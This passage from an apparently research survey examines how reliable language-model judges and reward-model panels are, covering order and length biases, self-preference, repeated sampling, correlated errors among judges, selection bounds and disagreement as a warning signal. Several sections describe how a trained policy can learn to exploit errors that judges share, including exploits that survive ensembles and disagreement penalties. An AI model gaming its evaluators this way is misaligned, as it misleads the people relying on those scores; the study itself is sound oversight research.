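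| Make the worse response longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| State that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Name the source, such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Jayarao and colleagues sampled the verdicts with some randomness, so a few verdicts would have changed anyway. Reasoning reduced the effect of every change but did not eliminate any of these effects.

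**Order of presentation** matters most when the responses are hard to tell apart. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B picked the same response in both orders for 88.5% of RewardBench pairs but only 68.9% of JudgeBench pairs. Judging each pair in both orders shows where the choice depends on order, but requires twice as many judgments. Scoring responses one at a time avoids the problem but often produces ties.

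Length had the largest effect in the table. Jayarao and colleagues measured it by having another model pad out the worse response. On the harder chat questions, this changed about 41% of the judge's verdicts without reasoning and 28% with reasoning. Trained scorers can have the same bias. A scalar model that Fein and colleagues trained on story pairs without balancing their lengths strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

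**Preference for the judge's own outputs** is harder to measure, because a judge may favour its own answers without recognising them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge can do this by marking wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The judge therefore overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Models from the same family may benefit most, because they are likely to share its mistakes.

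JudgeBench suggests that models have trouble spotting their own errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of pairs of GPT-4o's answers correctly, but only 44.8% of pairs of its own answers. The second set was harder in general, but GPT-4o's accuracy was less than three points lower on it. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so Claude favouring its own answers can't explain the drop.

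**Prompt wording** can change a judge's accuracy by several points. GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench with a prompt that asked only for a preference, and almost six points higher with one that told it to write its own answer before analysing both responses. Published scores often come from the best of several prompts. Fein and colleagues, for example, chose their prompt from five candidates after finding that automatic prompt-writing tools produced worse ones. A developer who writes a single prompt for a new task will probably get somewhat lower accuracy.

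Some judges also give passing scores to answers that have no content.

### Repeated samples from one judge

Random variation is the easiest kind of error to average out. Lail and Markham had each judge write a short explanation and then score each of a prompt's four responses from 1 to 10. They did this eight times and averaged each response's scores. GPT-5.4's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 71.7% to 81.5%. The cost rose fivefold rather than eightfold, because the provider charged for all eight verdicts but for reading each prompt only once.

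Part of this gain comes from breaking ties, which counted as mistakes. With one score per response, 20.4% of prompts ended in a tie, compared with 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. If every tie were between two responses, one of them correct, and a coin toss settled it, a single score would reach about 82% and the average of eight about 84%, a gain of about two points. That assumption favors the single score, because in some ties the correct response was probably not among those tied for first. The real improvement in ranking is therefore probably between two and ten points.

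Averaging improves accuracy much less for a judge that compares responses directly, because such a judge has few ties to break. Jayarao and colleagues combined several pairwise verdicts from their 4-billion-parameter judge. This tripled the computation and raised average accuracy from 79.1% to 80.0%.

This may explain why sampling several explanations brought little or no gain for Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, whose judges also compared two responses. Breaking ties is still useful, because a policy learns nothing from a tied group.

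Lail and Markham also found the following:

- Three samples gave about 70% of the gain from eight.
- Smaller models gained more. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest judge, improved from about 52% to 71.4%, almost matching a single score from the full model at 40% of its cost.
- Averaging helped even at a temperature of zero, a setting at which a model is supposed to give the same output every time. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.1%, because in practice the outputs still varied.
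- The spread of the eight scores was a poor warning of mistakes. If one judgement is wrong and another right, the wrong one has the wider spread about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal.

The last result is evidence against using variation in a judge's repeated scores to decide which responses to send to a person, because a judge that misinterprets a response can give it the same wrong score eight times.

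DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter generative reward model from 2025, is designed to sample several critiques of the same responses, each with its own scores, and add up the scores. Repeated sampling does not remove errors that the model makes consistently.

### A different prompt for the same judge

Changing the prompt can correct an error that a judge would repeat in every sample. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the prompt for each domain. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. With a single score per response, the added sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points, to 74.7%, at almost no extra cost. With eight samples as well, accuracy was 83.6%.

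The sentence made the judge's scores separate good responses from bad ones more clearly, but it did not make the scores less variable. With a single score, accuracy rose most in mathematics, from 61.2% to 73.2%, followed by safety, from 87.3% to 90.6%.

The same mathematics sentence had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy on the 183 mathematics prompts fell from 75.3% to 68.1% with one score and from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight. The drop with eight scores is too large to be easily explained by chance. Lail and Markham fixed the sentences in advance, so they did not tune them to suit either model. A developer who switches judges therefore has to test the prompt again.

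Adding an example response with its score to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by one or two points when it scored each response once. The example made no difference when eight of the judge's scores were averaged, perhaps because both methods mainly reduce random variation. Lail and Markham did not average scores across differently worded prompts, so their results do not show whether a panel of prompts would beat repeated samples from the best prompt.

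### Panels of different models

A different model can catch errors that one judge makes consistently. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single judge with a panel of diverse models, as Lail and Markham recount. More recent work suggests that small panels provide most of the benefit. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that gains level off at about three judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, because judges make many of the same errors.

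Adding a weaker model may also make a judge less accurate. Lail and Markham blended the scores of GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, choosing the weights on 80% of the prompts. On the remaining prompts, about 340, the blend scored 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for the larger model alone on the whole benchmark. With so few prompts the difference could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Both models come from the same developer, so this is a weak test of combining diverse models.

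Panel members can also discuss a case before they decide. Qian and colleagues describe a panel whose members first judge two responses independently. If they disagree, they read one another's arguments and may change their verdicts. If they still disagree, a final judge reads the whole discussion and decides.

In one example, a user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take four hours. Both responses answer 16 hours. One judge prefers the response with the clearer explanation, and another accepts the arithmetic and calls the responses equally good. A third points out that the shirts dry at the same time, so the answer is four hours and both responses are wrong. The final judge adopts this argument and declares a tie. A majority vote would have given the same verdict, but one of the two judges voting for a tie would have done so after accepting the wrong answer.

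This panel scored 94.5% on RewardBench, compared with 89.9% for the best single general-purpose model tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The panel combined different judges, but it also had nearly four times as many parameters, 260 billion in total.

### A panel condensed into one model

Qian and colleagues then trained a single 14-billion-parameter model, which they call JudgePanel, to imitate the panel. They ran the panel on 20,000 pairs of chatbot responses with human verdicts and kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human one. From these, the model learned to write whole discussions, including every speaker's part. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts, for changes of mind that led to them, for discussing only when it helped, and for following the format.

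JudgePanel scored 91.3% on RewardBench, 3.2 points below the full panel and 5.1 points above the model it started from. It took about half as long as the panel to judge 100 pairs. It also beat several larger models trained for judging, including DeepSeek-GRM, which scored 79.2% in the same comparison. Llama-3.3-70B, which had no special training as a judge, scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM, at 84.5%.

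JudgePanel scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, or 68.0% when it had to judge each pair correctly with the responses in both orders. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.1%, or 53.0% under the stricter rule. Qian and colleagues used 620 pairs instead of the original 350, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Training on discussions helped more than training on votes, mainly on difficult pairs. The researchers trained four versions of the model on different material and compared them before any reinforcement learning. RM-Bench, in the last column, tests whether a judge notices small differences in content.

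| Training material | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| One model's explanations | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Independent judgements and a majority vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Panel discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |

JudgePanel is a single model whose output looks like an ensemble's. The same network generates every speaker's part, so an error in its knowledge can appear in all of them. The benchmark scores show that it is a more accurate single judge, but they do not establish that it offers the protection separate models might give against a policy that learns to exploit one judge's errors.

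### Choosing among responses to the same prompt

Many studies report a judge's quality as a correlation with expert scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 such results from medical studies, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. A correlation across all prompts can be misleading for best-of-n sampling, where the judge chooses among responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a judge scores two responses to each of two prompts:

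| Prompt | Response | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | B | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | C | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | D | 2 | 3 |

The correlation across all four responses is 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse response for both prompts. The correlation is high because the judge correctly scores both responses to the first prompt above both responses to the second, but selection requires comparing responses to the same prompt. A researcher can measure that ability by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores before calculating the correlation, which gives −1 in this example.

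In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The correlation between GPT-5's scores, which ran from 0 to 100, and the reference scores that came with the data was 0.47 across all prompts but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, so a judge could get a respectable overall correlation mostly by recognising which prompts had produced good answers.

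Landesberg also calculated how much of the possible benefit of selection the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best response − quality of random pick)

GPT-5 chose the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and recovered 21% of the gap in quality between a random pick and a perfect one. If the four responses had qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick would average about 0.74 and a perfect one would get 0.90, so a 21% recovery would mean an average of about 0.78.

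Four other developers' or newer models gave the same pattern on a sample of 500 prompts, as did an older one, though the strongest judge did far better than GPT-5 had:

| Judge | Correlation, all prompts | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
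| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, so a judge may be marked down for disagreeing with a reference score that is wrong.

Ties explain much of GPT-5's poor result. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg then had it compare responses directly on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Among pairs that had tied on separate scores but where the reference preferred one response, direct comparison picked the better response 78.5% of the time.

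The pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised recovery. Direct comparison also did not always help. Landesberg found that, for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, having judges compare every pair among four responses did worse than having them score each response separately, after accounting for the tokens used.

Calibrating a judge's scores with a rising curve to match the reference scores better improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average. But it left recovery almost unchanged, because such a curve cannot reverse the order of two responses or separate a tie.

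Including responses that are easy to reject makes a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although it was no better at choosing among the original four responses. The focus domain of RewardBench 2 has a similar weakness, since its bad responses are off-topic by design.

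Judges can be much more reliable when they rank whole models. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a set of 74 questions from Brazilian exams for judgeships, four language-model judges ranked 23 models almost identically, with an agreement of 0.984 out of a maximum of 1. Averaging over many questions cancels many of the errors on individual answers. Best-of-n sampling does not benefit from this averaging, because it chooses a response separately for each prompt. GRPO likewise uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

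The candidates in Landesberg's main experiment came from differently configured or differently sized models. In best-of-n sampling, the candidates all come from one policy and may be harder to tell apart. A pilot with four responses from a single model had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. The pilot covered 24 prompts, too few for a reliable estimate.

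## Shared errors and the limits of disagreement

Averaging several judges' scores cancels the errors that differ from judge to judge and leaves the errors they share. The correlation between their errors therefore limits how much a panel can improve on a single judge. At the correlations researchers have measured, averaging nine judges reduces error about as much as averaging two judges with independent errors would.

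### The effective number of judges

Suppose J judges score a response, and each score is the response's true quality plus an error. Over many responses, each judge's errors average zero and have variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

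variance = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²·[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the actual panel's:

effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Averaging nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.4375 reduces error only as much as averaging 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4375) = 2 independent judges. The average of the nine has 71% of the typical error of one judge, compared with 33% if the nine were independent.

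Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 at this correlation. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by J gives 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J], and a larger panel shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/J. Three judges give an effective number of 1.6, and a hundred give only 2.26.

### Measured correlations

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured the average correlation between the errors of two judges, using nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The correlation was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 2.18 and a ceiling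 of about 2.6. On 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, the correlation was 0.440 and the effective number was 1.99, which is almost exactly the case worked out above.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% on the sentence pairs and beat the panel on RewardBench, 95.5% to 92.7%. But a developer can only find out which judge is best by testing them on labelled examples, so a panel may still be safer for a new task.

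Ambiguous questions explain some of the correlation. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most. For those pairs, the "right" answer is only the most popular one. But people face the same ambiguity, and Kohli estimated that ten annotators drawn at random were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

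Changing the prompt or the temperature did not make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number of independent judges between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason in writing first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Language models also share errors when they answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. For 349 open models on questions with more options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. One model from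 Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often just by being right:

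similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their agreement exceeds chance by 9 of a possible 18 percentage points, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The researchers' full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend has continued since 2025, the errors of judges on a panel of the newest models may be less independent than those of the panels in these studies.

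A judge may also be too lenient toward models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The study shows a correlation and cannot establish the cause, but it gives developers a reason not to use a judge closely related to the policy it is judging.

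### Errors in the reference

These correlations depend on the reference used to define an error. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Taken at face value, this correlation would limit any panel to about 1.5 effective judges.

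But if the human rating of a résumé is too low, every model appears to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If the noise has variance τ² and is independent of the judges' errors, then

measured correlation = (ρσ² + τ²) / (σ² + τ²).

If the reference were as noisy as the judges, a true correlation of 0.3 between the judges' errors would measure as 0.65. The average of a hundred people's labels is much less noisy than one person's rating, so Kohli's estimate is the more trustworthy of the two.

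### Mixing model families

In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between judges was only 0.047 higher within model families than across them, which gives only weak support to the common recommendation to build panels from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult comparisons.

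Lower correlation also matters less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

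Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false statements. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, while the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some cross-family pairs included weaker models, but even without those pairs the gain was at most about one percentage point. A developer choosing a second judge should therefore consider its accuracy before its family.

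An average correlation can also understate how often an entire panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.464 among 15 models, but all 15 failed on the same 16 of 480 questions. A standard statistical model of joint failures would need a correlation of 0.88 to produce that many. These shared failures matter most for the minimum rule, which overrates a bad response only when every member does. However, the models were answering questions rather than judging responses, and 16 failures give only a rough estimate.

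### What selection does to the remaining error

The variance of a panel's error describes typical responses, but selecting for high scores also selects for large positive errors. The selected response can therefore have a large error even when the typical error is small.

Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for a panel that picks the highest-scoring of K responses. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The overstatement is the selected response's score minus its true quality, and on average

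overstatement ≤ √(2v·log K).

The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error, so it is enough to bound the average of the largest. Let z₁ to z_K be the errors and t any positive number. Since e^(t·max z) is one of the terms e^(t·zₖ), it is no larger than their sum. Each term averages at most e^(t²v/2) under the assumption about large errors, so the sum averages at most K·e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2. This is smallest at t = √(2·log K/v), which gives the bound.

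The table gives the bound for K = 32 and σ² = 1. The last column gives the approximate average overstatement when quality and errors are both normally distributed and quality also has a variance of 1.

| Panel | v | Bound | Average in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 1.5 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.8 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.5 |

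Four independent judges halve the bound, but four judges with a correlation of 0.5 cut it by only a fifth. Adding more judges with that correlation never reduces the bound as much as four independent judges do.

If a panel's effective number of judges is m, then v = σ²/m, and the panel's bound for K^m responses equals a single judge's bound for K. Four judges with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 1.6, so they can choose among 32^1.6 = 256 responses with the same bound as one judge choosing among 32. Four independent judges could choose among 32^4, or about a million, with that bound.

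The bound is a worst case. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. They also prove that, on average, the selected response falls short of the best available one by at most twice the bound. In the simulations, this shortfall never exceeded 12% of that limit.

The bound is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. It extends to a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and stay within the same limits given what the search has learned. A policy that has found a way to exploit the panel breaks this condition, because the panel overrates its new responses on average.

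### An audit on mathematics problems

Afrin and Shihab also tested real scorers on 320 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, where an answer is either right or wrong. They used five trained reward models from three families and formed all 31 possible panels, from single models to all five. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each panel picked one. The researchers fitted and checked the aggregation rules on 200 problems and kept the other 120 for the final test.

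Using all five scorers instead of one reduced the overstatement by 0.107 on average, with quality scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It also raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only barely.

The choice of aggregation rule made no clear difference to the quality of the answers selected by the full panel:

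| Rule | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single scorer | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models shared biases | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the errors' covariance | 13 |

Apart from the best single scorer, the rules differ by one or two problems, which could easily be chance. A correct answer appeared among the 32 candidates for 44 of the 120 problems, so perfect selection could have solved no more than 44. The best single scorer overrated the answers it selected by 0.104 more than the plain mean did, which suggests that a panel is better at preventing inflated scores than at finding good answers.

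The audit covers one task and one very weak model that solved about 3% of the problems per attempt. It used best-of-n selection and did not train a policy against the panels. The scorers were small reward models, so the result may not hold for panels of strong prompted judges.

In a separate test, a panel of four of these scorers had an effective number of about 1.5. At K = 32, the panel's overstatement was 33% lower than a single scorer's with one generator and 46% lower with another, but the loss of quality relative to the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. The researchers measured errors against one held-out reward model, whose own mistakes would make the scorers' errors look more correlated than they are.

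### Training against an ever larger ensemble

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) includes a theorem about what happens to a trained policy as its ensemble grows. The paper treats the n members as independent results of the same training process, such as runs with different random seeds. The policy maximises the mean of the members' rewards, minus a KL penalty. Let r̄ be the average reward that the process would give a response over infinitely many runs.

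As the number of ensemble members n grows, the gap between the policy's true reward and that of a policy trained on r̄ shrinks as 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as many members.

If r̄ equals true quality, a large enough ensemble is almost as good as a perfect reward model. But if the training process tends to produce reward models that overrate lists by half a point, r̄ overrates lists by half a point too. At a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the probability of a reply with a list, relative to an equally good reply without one, by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 150. Adding members doesn't remove this preference, because it only makes the ensemble's reward a more precise estimate of r̄. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the exploits that survived in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

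The proof has two parts. First, the mean of n independent, bounded rewards approaches r̄ at a rate of 1/√n. Second, the true rewards of policies trained on two different reward functions differ by at most a constant times the distance between those functions.

That constant can be very large when the KL penalty is weak. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, its worst-case value is about 7 at a KL weight of 1 and about 5 billion at 0.1. The theorem therefore describes the limit an ensemble approaches as it grows, but guarantees very little about an ensemble of five. It also assumes that training finds the optimal policy, and the researchers did not test ensembles experimentally.

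### Why a shared error leaves no trace in the scores

Averaging the members of an ensemble does not remove the errors they share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among the members cannot reveal those errors.

Let q be a response's true quality and eⱼ judge j's error, so that the judge's score is rⱼ = q + eⱼ. Now suppose that the true quality was really q + h and that every judge's error was eⱼ − h, where h can be any number. The scores stay the same:

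(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ = rⱼ

The difference between any two judges' scores is still eᵢ − eⱼ. The variance, the minimum and everything else a developer could calculate from the scores are also unchanged, but the average error has changed by h. The scores fit both descriptions equally well, so a developer can only tell them apart using information from outside the panel.

In the earlier five-member example, response C received scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1 and 1.9. These scores are equally consistent with a good response of quality 2.0 that every member rates accurately and a poor response of quality 0 that every member overrates by about two points.

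Judges can still share errors after calibration makes their errors average zero, because h can differ between responses. For example, they could all overrate long answers and underrate short ones by the same amount.

Low disagreement can even accompany a less reliable average. If disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean, its expected value is

disagreement = σ²·(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

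provided that no judge is systematically harsher than the others on a given prompt. For four judges with σ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

The last two columns always add up to σ², so when individual judges are equally accurate, a panel whose judges disagree less has a less accurate average. A developer who chooses the panel with more agreement could therefore end up with the worse one.

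### How well disagreement works as a warning

The proof concerns errors that all judges share. Disagreement can still reveal an error that only one judge makes, so its practical value depends on how common each kind of error is.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement was no better than chance at choosing which comparisons to label, and then tested whether it tracks error. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. Because they knew the right answer for every comparison, they could measure the ensembles' error on each one.

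Disagreement among the ensemble's members was a weak guide to particular mistakes. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ordered the comparisons perfectly by error. Larger models and larger ensembles did somewhat better. The ensemble's average prediction was nevertheless well calibrated, so when it gave a summary an 80% chance of winning, that summary won about 80% of the time.

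Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models separately, because the members of their 2022 ensemble all shared one pretrained model. Separate pretraining did make Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles more robust, so the 2022 result may understate how useful disagreement can be in a more varied ensemble.

The majority answer of Kohli's nine judges, which come from different developers, was wrong more often when they disagreed, but the judges also shared errors. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their answer was wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

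Checking every pair with a dissenting judge would find about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%, but would require checking 681 pairs. Checking the same number at random would find 68% of the errors, so disagreement helps, though on a task this ambiguous it still leaves many pairs to check.

Gorbett and colleagues found that disagreement between two models exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. Both models made the other 60%.

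These results come from fixed sets of claims and comparisons, and training can make disagreement less useful. A policy trained with a penalty for disagreement may learn mainly the exploits on which the judges or reward models agree, because the penalty does not apply to them.

Disagreement could also help developers decide which prompts to collect preference data on. Afrin and Shihab tried this in a training experiment with three random seeds and found no reliable benefit, but the experiment was too small to rule one out.

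### Assumptions that go beyond the scores

Some methods try to estimate the errors that judges share and correct for them. Each adds an assumption or a source of information beyond the scores, so these methods do not contradict the proof.

Standard methods for combining votes treat each vote as independent evidence, so nine matching votes from similar judges produce high confidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* shows that this can lead to confidently wrong answers, and proposes models in which one judge's vote can depend on another's. The simplest of these models still uses a weighted vote, but the weights account for correlation between judges.

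Kohli's results suggest that reweighting judges has limited benefits. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on a reasoning task. More stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct answers to estimate each judge's accuracy.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared biases such as a preference for long answers. Their method assumes that a few hidden factors affect many judges at once, and that one of them is quality. For numerical scores, it works in three steps:

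1. It calculates which judges' scores still vary together after accounting for all the other judges' scores.
2. It divides these relationships into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many of them.
3. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality, and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor.

Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. Afrin and Shihab's audit showed no sign of a benefit over the plain mean.

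The result depends on the third step, which assumes that quality is the main reason judges' scores rise and fall together. That may well be true for ordinary responses. But a policy in training could learn to write responses that differ mostly in length or confidence, and CARE might then mistake the judges' shared bias toward those traits for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the quality factor when the assumption is doubtful. Those examples bring in outside information, and so does checking the policy with a scorer that wasn't used in its training.

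Logic can provide outside information without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error, and a developer can count such cases without knowing which claim is true.

Counting contradictions gives only a minimum for the number of errors. If two models both accept a false claim and reject its true opposite, their verdicts are as consistent as correct ones, so the count misses the error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, depending on the dataset, but the minimums calculated from contradictions were only 2% to 11%. The method also needs claims with clear opposites, so it is easier to apply to factual statements than to the overall quality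 of a response.

The researchers also trained a detector on labelled examples to find shared errors from the models' internal activations. Given one false claim and one true claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On datasets it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to between 64% and 66%.

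## Training a policy against a prompted judge

Training updates the policy after every batch to raise its scores from the prompted judge, so a kind of output that the judge wrongly rewards can become the policy's usual output even if it is rare on a fixed test. Two studies from 2026 trained policies against many judges to find out which judges stayed reliable, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict.

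### Judges trained to imitate a gold scorer

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold-scorer experiment with language models as both the gold scorer and the proxies. The gold scorer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which reasoned at length and then scored each response from 0 to 9. The researchers used its output on about 164,000 responses to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

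Judges without reasoning learned to output the score immediately. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold scorer's written reasoning along with its scores, a step known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)²/81,

which is 0.89 for a judge that is three points off and 0 for one that is nine points off. This second step mainly taught the judges to finish their answers properly. Before it, between 5% and 10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because they never stopped. Afterwards the share was below 1%.

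The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Each run took about five days. Throughout training, the training judge and the gold scorer graded the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

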